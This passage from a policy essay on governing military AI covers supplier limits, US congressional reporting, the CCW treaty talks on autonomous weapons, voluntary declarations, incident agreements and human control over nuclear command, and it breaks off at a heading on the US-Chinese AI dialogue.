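A company can set limits much faster than a legislature, and can cover uses that no law addresses. NSPM-11, for instance, forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", while Anthropic wanted to exclude domestic mass surveillance even if the law allowed it. A supplier may also know more than its customer about where a model fails. If the supplier believes a model isn't reliable enough to choose targets, refusing to sell it for that purpose is ordinary product safety.

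But these limits apply to only one company's product. NSPM-11 tells agencies to obtain AI from many suppliers, so the Pentagon can often buy a model with fewer restrictions. A supplier may also be unable to see how the armed forces use its model on a classified network, and could drop its limits to win the next contract. Voters have no say in these limits, and a treaty partner couldn't rely on them.

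The democratic objection to AI suppliers setting limits on military use is that voters elect governments, not companies, to decide how their armed forces fight. If each supplier set its own limits, a few executives could block an operation that both the president and Congress had approved. Their terms might also reflect commercial interests or personal politics as easily as concern for civilians.

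This objection is strongest when a company tries to stop an operation that already depends on its product. It is much weaker when the company states its limits before signing, because the government can still buy elsewhere. Democracies also generally let businesses decline work they consider wrong or unsafe. A government can refuse the terms and end the contract without labelling the company a security risk, which affects the company's business with every other defence contractor. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has assessed that figure.

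The objection also supports legislative limits more than it supports leaving everything to the executive. Congress has not decided whether the Pentagon may use AI in fully autonomous weapons, so the dispute was between a company's policy and a department's policy, neither of which legislators had voted on.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

The U.S. Congress has so far concentrated on finding out what the Pentagon does. The annual defence authorisation acts have created three duties, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. The third is in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

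| Act | What the Pentagon must report | When | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days | Changes to other documents, such as targeting doctrine |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including legal reviews since the 2026 amendment | Every year to the end of 2029 | Targeting aids, and weapons that officials class as semi-autonomous |
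| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver under the directive, with its rationale, expected duration and a description of the weapon | Within 30 days of the waiver | Weapons that never needed the senior review |

The waiver rule also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon can't avoid the rule by renaming the policy. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Officials must state how long they expect a waiver to last, so legislators can ask why one justified as urgent is still in force two years later.

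None of the three duties gives Congress time to prevent a mistake. Suppose the Pentagon waives the senior review for the drone with a 3.9% chance of a wrongful attack per flight, and the army flies it ten times a day. By the time the 30-day notice is due, the drone will have made 300 flights, and we would expect about 12 of them to have included a wrongful attack. Congress could require notice before first use, with an exception for real emergencies. It could also require the error rate from the trials, with the denominator, because a description of the weapon and a rationale don't show how dangerous the weapon is.

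Notification only works if legislators use what they learn. They can hold hearings, withhold money or write a new law. In their August 2026 letter, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth 26 questions about the test office, including whether companies had helped decide which programmes it would stop overseeing. A letter can't compel an answer, but a committee majority can issue subpoenas. The Senate also has to confirm the four-star officer who would lead the Autonomous Warfare Command.

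### An inquiry by the House of Lords

In 2023 the British House of Lords appointed a special committee to examine policy on AI in weapon systems. The committee took evidence in public and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The report recommended, among other things, that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined to do so in its 2024 reply.

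JSP 936, the defence ministry's rules on dependable AI, followed in November 2024. But the ministry had already published a policy on responsible AI in 2022, so it is hard to credit the inquiry with the decision to write rules. The inquiry's clearer effect was to make ministers defend their position in public. Committees like this one can question a whole policy, including the refusal to define its subject, while American waiver notices don't prompt such broad questions. However, the Lords can't withhold defence spending, and members don't learn from a general inquiry when a particular weapon enters service.

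### The bills before Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would go beyond reporting and write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer remove it by revising its own policy. It would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

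These records would help investigators work out what caused a bad strike. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Calculating failure rates from those reports would also require a record of how often each system was used.

In the draft, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Republican majority accepted text based mostly on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. This suggests that both parties can support conditions on these weapons even though they disagree about the test office or Anthropic. Other Democratic senators had proposed more specific protections against domestic surveillance, but the committee didn't adopt them in full.

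The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill in June, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Section 917 appears only in the Senate's version. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take over the committees in January 2027, with Reed in line to lead the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the autonomy provisions drop out of this year's bill, Reed, who helped write them, will be well placed to revive them.

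The new committees may find it harder to get information from suppliers. On 20 November President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged, and the order covers subcontractors. A committee investigating a model's failure in service could still demand the Pentagon's test results, but it might never see the company's warnings to the Pentagon about that model.

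## Treaty rules for autonomous weapons

Congress can restrict only American forces, so restricting other countries' autonomous weapons requires an international agreement. Most governments have sought one through the CCW, the 1980 convention on weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its parties decided in 2016 to set up the expert group on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a list of possible elements for a future instrument, but only after removing much of the wording on how predictably a weapon must behave.

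### Ban some weapons, limit the rest

Most treaty proposals have two tiers. The first prohibits weapons that nobody could control or use lawfully. The second permits other autonomous weapons under conditions such as a time limit or a duty to test. The December 2025 draft by the expert group (the CCW GGE on LAWS) shows how this could work.

Its first tier would ban the use of autonomous weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise can't comply with the law of war. It would also ban using any autonomous weapon whose effects the attacker can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second ban depends on the circumstances, so the drone from the earlier examples might be allowed over empty desert but not along a road full of refugees.

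Both bans largely restate existing law. The ICRC and some governments also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would go beyond existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't pose a significant risk of violations, because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering when it strikes. It also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups would acquire them. Neither the December draft nor the July draft that followed included such a ban.

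Under the second tier of the December draft, states would limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. A person would have to approve any significant change to the mission. The draft also called for testing, training and understandable controls.

These conditions leave a lot open for the drone. They give no figures, so a state could set a time limit of 20 minutes or 20 hours. Weapons should be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a drone with a self-destruct timer wouldn't need an abort link. A limit on attacks per weapon doesn't restrict a drone that destroys itself in its only attack. An army could launch 100 of them and, at the 3.9% risk per flight calculated earlier, expect about four flights to include a wrongful attack. However, the draft also mentions limiting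 the scale of the whole operation, and a state that took this seriously would cap the number of launches.

Most of the second tier also used "should" instead of "must". At a consultation in January, some participants objected that legal reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

### What the experts adopted

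The following week, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted text to a preparatory meeting, where governments also explained what they had gained and lost. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting.

The most contested element was the definition. In den Bosch recorded how the group understood it in a session just before adoption, and the United Nations also transcribed that session. A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but didn't adopt them. There is an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, but the drone wouldn't qualify because its operator chooses only a type of vehicle.

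The exception resembles the one in Directive 3000.09, but the rest of the definition could cover more than the directive does, because the directive's coverage depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. The chair's reading may not settle future disputes, because it is a statement for the record and not part of the definition's text.

A weapon can meet the definition and still be lawful, as a ship's defensive gun could be under the second tier. The table compares the main elements with earlier drafts and marks those that require safety engineering.

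| Element | Earlier drafts | Adopted text | Safety-engineering duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that can't be used lawfully | Included | Kept, in language that Brazil considers diluted | Partly: lawyers need evidence of what the weapon does |
| Ban on use when effects can't be anticipated and limited | Included | Dropped | Yes |
| Control and human judgement | Included, with detailed measures | Kept, with fewer practical measures | Partly: operators need working controls |
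| Human approval of significant changes to the mission | Included | Dropped | Yes |
| Understanding the weapon's effects | Included, with testing in realistic conditions | Kept, but France wants more work on the technical details of tests | Yes |
| Reliability, predictability and traceability | Missing in December, included in June and July | Dropped | Yes |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Included | Dropped | Yes: engineers must show what changed |
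| Reducing bias | Included | Kept | Yes |
| Human responsibility and accountability | Included | Kept | Mostly no, although investigators need records |

Governments kept the general principles but not several provisions that would have specified what engineers should demonstrate. The ICRC complained that the text restates general rules of law without giving developers and users the specific operational guidance they need.

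For military AI, the most damaging omission may be the review of modified weapons. If a state reviewed a drone once and then retrained its classifier every month, the adopted elements would not specifically require a second review. Parties to Additional Protocol I would still have to review new weapons, but they would have to decide for themselves when an update makes a weapon new.

### How "predictability" disappeared

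Acheson reports that some participants in January noticed that the December draft lacked previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability. The chair's draft of 5 June restored the three terms, and in July he included explainability alongside them, possibly for the first time.

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch circulated another revision. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he acknowledged that some governments objected to these terms because they were not agreed concepts in the law of war and had no shared interpretation. Since many others considered the paragraph essential, he kept it and added an explanation of what each concept required, but the paragraph was dropped the following night.

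States could have met this objection by agreeing on definitions. It was a reasonable objection, since one government might call a weapon predictable if it performs well on average, while another might require its engineers to be able to explain each attack. For the drone, predictability could mean an upper limit on the proportion of civilian vehicles it attacks in stated conditions. Reliability could include how often its timer and boundary work, and traceability could mean that its logs record which software version selected a target and what its sensors detected. Engineers know how to test reliability and traceability, and although predictability is harder to test, they can calculate how many trials are needed.

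A conscientious army would do much of this work anyway, because commanders can't limit a weapon's effects without knowing what they are. The adopted text still requires that the weapon's use and likely effects can be understood. In den Bosch had softened this requirement on 3 September because he thought it difficult to ensure that people actually understand a weapon. A state might satisfy the softer version with an accurate manual, even if its operators haven't read it. The dropped paragraph would have added a common standard that other governments could cite when an army doesn't do this work.

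In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reports that two diplomatic sources told Reuters the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also names both among the states that weakened the text. The group still welcomed the definition and the link between human control and legal compliance, and most governments that had wanted more considered the text a good enough basis for starting negotiations.

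### Is existing law enough?

The United States' main argument against a treaty is that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It prefers something closer to guidelines, and a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. Russia, India and Turkey support that position.

The United States also argues that the experts need more time. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate said they had not agreed how existing rules apply in detail to these weapons, or when and how a state should review a modified one. The delegate asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings and with subgroups for legal and technical questions. The United States also wants governments to voluntarily exchange information about their practice, to inform the drafting and build confidence. The question of when and how to review modified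 weapons is indeed unsettled, as the Pentagon's own directive leaves it to judgement. It is less clear why states must settle it before negotiating, since they could do so during the negotiations.

Russia sees no convincing case for any new limits. Its delegate argued that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The claim about reducing harm may be true of some weapons in some conditions, but it depends on their error rates, and outsiders don't have that data for Russian weapons such as the V2U. Letting each state choose its own form of control would make a common standard almost impossible.

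Israel called the CCW the best forum and stressed that the adopted text doesn't prejudge the legal status of any future instrument. Reuters later named Israel among the countries that opposed binding rules. India argued that states face different security threats, and that rules should neither stigmatise new technology nor impede legitimate research. Turkey wanted it on record that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data.

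China's position is between the two camps. It told the meeting that it supports developing rules for new technologies within the convention, but asked only for a next mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper, China listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a ban applied only to weapons with all five, it would not cover a drone with an abort link. China could then support a ban in principle without giving up many weapons that armies are likely to want.

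Austria, Brazil and their allies want a binding protocol with prohibitions and regulations. Austria's delegate argued that without legal clarity, states will develop many national interpretations that undermine the law. The secrecy of states' weapons reviews supports this concern. New Zealand added that a binding instrument would set common standards and last longer than a political understanding. Norway responded to the argument for more discussion by noting that negotiators could bring in technical experts when needed, as they did for rules on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s.

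*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls weapons that target people an ethical problem as well as a legal one. It warns that talks focused on legal compliance could neglect the wider importance of meaningful human control. The ICRC also wants these weapons banned, but its case rests more on the risk of unlawful attacks. In principle, evidence could more easily overturn that case, although the ICRC doubts that any realistic evidence would be enough.

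### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva on 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. These conferences are held every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, according to AP. Human Rights Watch (2026) explained before the conference that campaigners wanted a one-year mandate for a binding protocol. The talks overran and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

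The parties gave a group of governmental experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews reports that the group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Farge reported for Reuters that about 100 countries had supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. She attributed the weaker outcome to Russian opposition in particular.

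The new mandate goes further than the previous one because experts are now to draft the instrument itself, not just formulate elements of it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a legal advocacy group, thought governments had simply postponed the decision. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

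Postponing the choice of legal status will make the drafting harder. A government might accept a strict testing requirement in a guideline but refuse it in a treaty. If it doesn't know which it is drafting, the cautious course is to resist anything strict. Turkey, for example, joined the September consensus only on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations, and maintained that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The experts could therefore spend two years agreeing on a text and then lose parts of it when they discuss whether it should be binding.

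### What consensus does to a text

Under the convention's consensus practice, a single party can block a decision. On 3 September, for example, In den Bosch deleted a paragraph saying that states "shall" refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. Some governments had rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought that changing it to "should" might weaken duties states already had.

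The rule also favors countries that are content with the status quo. If talks fail, Russia keeps its weapons and remains free to develop more, while Austria gets nothing, so Austria has more reason to compromise. In September it complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still joined the consensus.

Each party to the CCW chooses which of its protocols to accept, but a protocol could still affect countries that decline to join it, which may be why governments fight so hard over one. If enough states followed it out of a sense of legal obligation, it could help create customary law, which generally binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Turkey evidently had this in mind when it specified that accepting the September wording did not mean recognising it as settled customary law.

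Consensus also has advantages. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, notes that the parties include all the major military powers. A text they have accepted is harder for them to dismiss later. The United States formally approached at least six governments about the September draft, which one diplomat took as evidence that it wanted an agreement. The same procedure produced the ban on blinding lasers once the United States stopped opposing it. A prohibition is possible under consensus, but only if every government that might object decides it can accept one.

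### Ways round a veto

Governments that lose patience with the expert group have three main alternatives.

| Route | How it starts | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conference under Article 8 of the CCW | A majority of the parties agrees to a written proposal | Not at the start, but possibly when the conference adopts a protocol |
| General Assembly process | UN members vote for a mandate | No, if the mandate allows decisions by vote |
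| Treaty among willing states | One or more governments invite others to negotiate | No |

The first option would keep the work inside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots explains that if a state proposes a protocol in writing, the UN Secretary-General must ask all the parties for their views. If at least 65 of the 128 agree, he convenes a conference open to every country. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in September that supported moving to negotiations, which would meet the threshold, but states that support negotiations in a speech may not agree to bypass the United States and Russia. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, which was by consensus. Opponents could use that to argue for a veto at the end.

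The General Assembly has the widest support. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 states in favour, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. Stop Killer Robots recorded 156 for the previous year's resolution. The ICRC described the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", so a vote for it may not mean support for binding rules. That would help explain why far more states voted for it than the roughly 100 that wanted such rules in November, or the 130 that Stop Killer Robots counts as supporters of a legally binding instrument.

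The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty without unanimous support, though it can't force any country to join. It did so with the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions on international arms sales. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a UN conference in March 2013, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. Russia and China both abstained. China joined in 2020, which shows that a country can join a treaty it didn't support at first, but Russia still hasn't.

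Governments negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW after it failed to ban either weapon. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one, which they concluded in 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate, and states adopted the resulting treaty in 2008. Both treaties ban a whole category of weapon, and reluctant military powers could not veto either one.

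The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. The treaties helped make these weapons disreputable, and members destroyed large stockpiles, but they couldn't prevent outsiders from using them. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Members can also leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to withdraw from the landmine treaty because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure if its members believed a neighbour was gaining an advantage from weapons they had given up.

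Singapore made this objection in September. It shares the aim of binding rules, but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that can build and operate these weapons. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against moving them out of the CCW, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. Stop Killer Robots, however, considers starting negotiations more important than the choice of forum, and wants willing states to go ahead if others refuse.

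The absence of the main producers would weaken some kinds of treaty more than others. A ban on weapons that target people could work much like the landmine treaty. Members could write it without anyone's test results, apply it to their own forces and exports, and use it to put pressure on other countries. Technical standards would lose more, because the governments with the most experience of how these weapons fail would not help write them. Members might set an error limit that no existing system can meet, or one so loose that every system passes. Members allied with the United States would also need to decide whether their troops could take part in operations that rely on American weapons the treaty forbids its members to own.

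## Voluntary commitments, incident agreements and nuclear command

A government that won't join a treaty may still promise to test its military AI properly, or agree with a rival on how their forces should behave when they meet. These measures don't limit which weapons a state may own, so they are easier to accept than a ban. Some require little work from safety engineers beyond help with a published policy, but others fail unless machines behave exactly as their owners have announced.

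### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. Vergun reported 47 endorsements that November in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and 11 more states joined over the next year.

The declaration covers all military AI, including targeting aids and supply software as well as weapons. Under its most demanding provision, states should test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI systems "within their well-defined uses and across their entire life-cycles". If a system keeps learning, they should also make sure that its critical safety features haven't degraded. An engineer could build a safety case around this provision, but it sets no error rate, and the state that owns the system decides which tests are "appropriate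 and rigorous".

Under the training provision, states should ensure that people who use a system, or approve its use, understand its limits well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. A short course might satisfy it, although Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggested that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to over-rely on it. The shut-off provision is also loose. States should be able to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, but the provision lists deactivation only as an example.

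The declaration's status in the United States is now unclear. It isn't legally binding and has no withdrawal procedure, so a government could drop it without announcing it. The Biden administration launched it, and the present administration has since declined to sign a similar summit text. However, Directive 3000.09 still requires American forces to do much of the same testing and training for weapons, whatever happens to the declaration.

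### The summits and the General Assembly

Separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have also produced voluntary texts, but have lost support among the major powers.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
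| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | No | No |

Of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit, 35 initially signed the declaration, according to Waldersee (2026) in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The later figure comes from the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, doubts whether there will be another summit.

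The REAIM (2026) document is more practical than the American declaration in several respects. It invites states to tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it, keep audit trails, report incidents and prepare for investigations with digital forensics. It also recommends a structured period of familiarisation before operators use a system in operations. The drafters acknowledged that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for assuring them. Unlike the declaration, however, the document has no provision for shutting down a system that misbehaves, and it only asks states to "consider" risk assessments before deployment.

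The UN General Assembly has adopted two resolutions on military AI in general. The first, 79/239 of December 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The second, 80/58 of late 2025, followed his report and arranged informal discussions in Geneva. Neither resolution requires states to do any testing. The Assembly's advantage over the REAIM summits is that it includes countries such as Russia, which has never endorsed a REAIM text.

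### Thirteen proposals for building confidence

Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, reduce the risk of misunderstandings and accidents without limiting arms. They became prominent after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union realised they could stumble into a nuclear war neither wanted. In June 1963, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline.

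Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre examined 13 possible measures for military AI in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They presented these as ideas for further study, not as recommendations. The table lists ten, each with the main drawback they identified.

| Measure | What engineers would need to provide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles for responsible use | Evidence that programmes follow them | They ring hollow if the state acts differently |
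| Talks between academics | Experts who can discuss failures openly | They commit no government to anything |
| Talks between armed forces | Clear accounts of how a system behaves near other forces | They are hardest to hold when trust is lowest |
| A code of conduct | Definitions precise enough to follow | A state that holds back is exposed if others cheat |
| Public statements by leaders on the importance of testing | A test programme that matches the statements | Officials could use accident risk as an excuse for inaction |
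| Published test procedures | Descriptions that leave out technical secrets | Rivals may learn to field better weapons |
| International test standards | Agreed methods and terms | The same, and nobody can enforce the standards |
| Joint civilian research on AI safety | Work on failures that civilian systems share | Rivals may apply the findings to weapons |
| Markings on autonomous vehicles | A signal that matches the current mode | States may deceive, and observers may misunderstand |
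| Areas closed to autonomous systems | A boundary that the system can't cross | Governments may fear weakening their territorial claims |

Markings for autonomous vessels are difficult to get right. A vessel can switch from remote control to autonomy in seconds, so painted markings won't work. A radio signal would have to change with the mode and be hard to fake. If navies forgive a machine's mistakes more readily than a captain's, a captain who wants to harass a rival has a reason to mark the vessel as autonomous. Closed areas are easier, because other states can see whether a vessel has crossed the boundary.

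Earlier measures have a mixed record. India and China had several for their disputed border, but their soldiers still clashed there in 2020. Both sides mostly kept to their earlier agreement not to use firearms, which Horowitz and Scharre think probably reduced the death toll.

### How Incidents at Sea works

The most promising model for AI is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. The agreement didn't limit how many ships either side had, what they carried or where they sailed. It set rules for encounters:

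- Ships follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and those watching another ship keep a safe distance.
- Crews don't simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Ships signal their intentions with agreed codes, and warn others when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities that endanger ships or aircraft.
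- After a collision, the two navies exchange information through their naval attachés. Delegations also meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

Naval officers could settle complaints without a public quarrel between governments. They could also see whether a ship had kept its distance, so neither navy had to inspect the other's equipment. The agreement worked less well when the governments disagreed about where ships were allowed to sail. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet government considered closed to them.

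The United States and China made similar agreements in 1998 and 2014, but their ships and aircraft have still had dangerous encounters. Rules help prevent accidents when both crews want to avoid them, but do much less when one side takes risks to make a political point.

### A collision between uncrewed vessels

Horowitz and Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement" along these lines. Suppose an American and a Chinese patrol vessel, both uncrewed, approach each other head-on in disputed waters at 20 knots each. They will cover the last kilometre between them in about 49 seconds, which is too short for a call between capitals. The agreement would have to do most of its work beforehand. It could operate like this:

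1. Before deployment, each navy tells the other where its vessels will operate, how much distance they will keep, which way they will turn and when they may fire.
2. As the vessels approach, each broadcasts that it is operating autonomously and turns in the declared direction. Neither navy can see the other's software, but both can see whether the vessel turned.
3. If one vessel doesn't turn, the other slows down, and an operator on shore tries to take control. A vessel that has lost its communications link stops by itself.
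4. If the vessels collide, both hold their fire and stay where they are. Their software must not interpret the impact as an attack.
5. Duty officers speak on a military hotline. They establish whether anyone ordered the manoeuvre, whether there are explosives on board and who will recover the wreckage.
6. Each navy preserves its vessel's records and gives the other the tracks, times and radio messages, but not the source code. It withdraws other vessels with the same software until engineers find the cause.
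7. At their next regular meeting, the navies compare findings and change the rules if necessary.

Engineers need evidence that a system will behave as declared. If a navy promises that its vessels will always turn right but deploys one that occasionally turns left, it makes collisions more likely, because the other side will rely on the promise.

A state could also declare its rules without an agreement. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of vessels that fire back but never shoot first. If every state adopted this rule, fights should start only by mistake. Suppose there are 50 encounters a day, each between two vessels, and each vessel wrongly concludes that it is under fire in one encounter in 10,000. A vessel would then open fire by mistake about once every 100 days, and the other would return fire as programmed. The navies would need evidence of a much lower error rate, or a rule that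 a person must approve any return fire.

Rules also have to survive the pressures of war. Older laws of naval warfare restricted how warships could attack merchant ships, but submarines had to surface to follow these laws, which left them exposed. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare during the First World War. Requiring a vessel to stop when it loses its communications link has a similar weakness, because an enemy could halt a whole fleet by jamming the links. The rule could work for peacetime patrols, when both navies want to avoid a fight, but not for combat.

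### Should rivals share safety methods?

Helping an opponent handle its weapons safely has a precedent. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could detonate one without a code from higher command. That December a Pentagon official described the locks in public, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States would be safer if Soviet officers couldn't launch a weapon without authority either. But such cooperation has limits. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan secure its arsenal, but reportedly didn't hand over the lock technology, and Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain hidden switches.

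A lock makes a bomb harder to misuse without making it more accurate, but AI test methods are harder to separate from performance. A trial that shows how often a drone mistakes farm trucks for troop carriers also shows how often it overlooks real carriers, and engineers will want to fix both problems. Horowitz and Scharre therefore warn that better testing could help an adversary field more effective weapons. A government has to decide which it fears more, an adversary with more effective weapons or one with unreliable weapons.

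The case for sharing safety work with an adversary is strongest for systems whose failures could start or widen a war. A faulty early-warning system, for example, endangers any country that its owner might attack by mistake. The case is more mixed for drones, because an enemy drone that hits decoys helps the defending army, but one that attacks farm trucks harms the people the army is meant to protect.

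Governments can also choose what they share. They can share formulas for the number of trials, formats for incident reports and basic designs for timers without revealing much about a weapon. Test images and lists of patterns that fool a classifier are much more sensitive, because an enemy could use them to improve its own weapons or attack other people's.

The United States now seems willing to share some methods. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices with China for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He was talking about AI models in general, but armed forces also use commercial models, so better evaluations could improve military systems in both countries.

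### AI in nuclear command

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Talks on AI in Geneva earlier that year had gone badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to American export controls.

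The official wording of the Peru accord is narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the newspaper describes it. Under that wording, a government could let AI detect incoming missiles, judge whether an attack was under way and draft a response, as long as a person gave the order.

That gap matters because a leader's decision depends on the warning, which can be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. Suppose an AI model checks sensor data for an attack once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check in a million, or about once every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, and the model would detect it, about 99.8% of its alarms will still be false. A leader who hears only that the model is right 999,999 times in a million could easily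 assume that an alarm is almost certainly real. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train or test such a model on.

Other statements come closer to covering this risk. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. The first version of the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) included a comparable clause, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The Seoul summit's Blueprint mentioned them, but the A Coruña text doesn't.

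American law treats human control of nuclear weapons mainly as a matter of policy. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". A stricter bill from 2023, which would have barred federal spending on launches by autonomous systems, did not become law. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. More than 100 states supported the resolution, but Russia voted against it, as did the United States, even though Congress had endorsed the principle of human control.

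The last two of Horowitz and Scharre's proposals concern nuclear weapons. One is an agreement that only people may decide to launch them. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one called Perimeter. A dead hand could be stabilising in one way, since leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, but a software fault could start a nuclear war. Cheating on the agreement would matter relatively little, because most states would probably sign only if they already kept people in control and had their own reasons to continue.

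The other proposal is to ban uncrewed submarines, bombers and other reusable platforms that carry nuclear weapons. A crew on board can physically prevent a launch if the software fails or a hacker takes over. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no country with such a platform, which would make a ban easier to agree on. But the ban would exempt missiles, torpedoes and other one-way vehicles, so a country could keep a nuclear-armed underwater drone by classing it as a torpedo.

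### The US-Chinese AI dialogue

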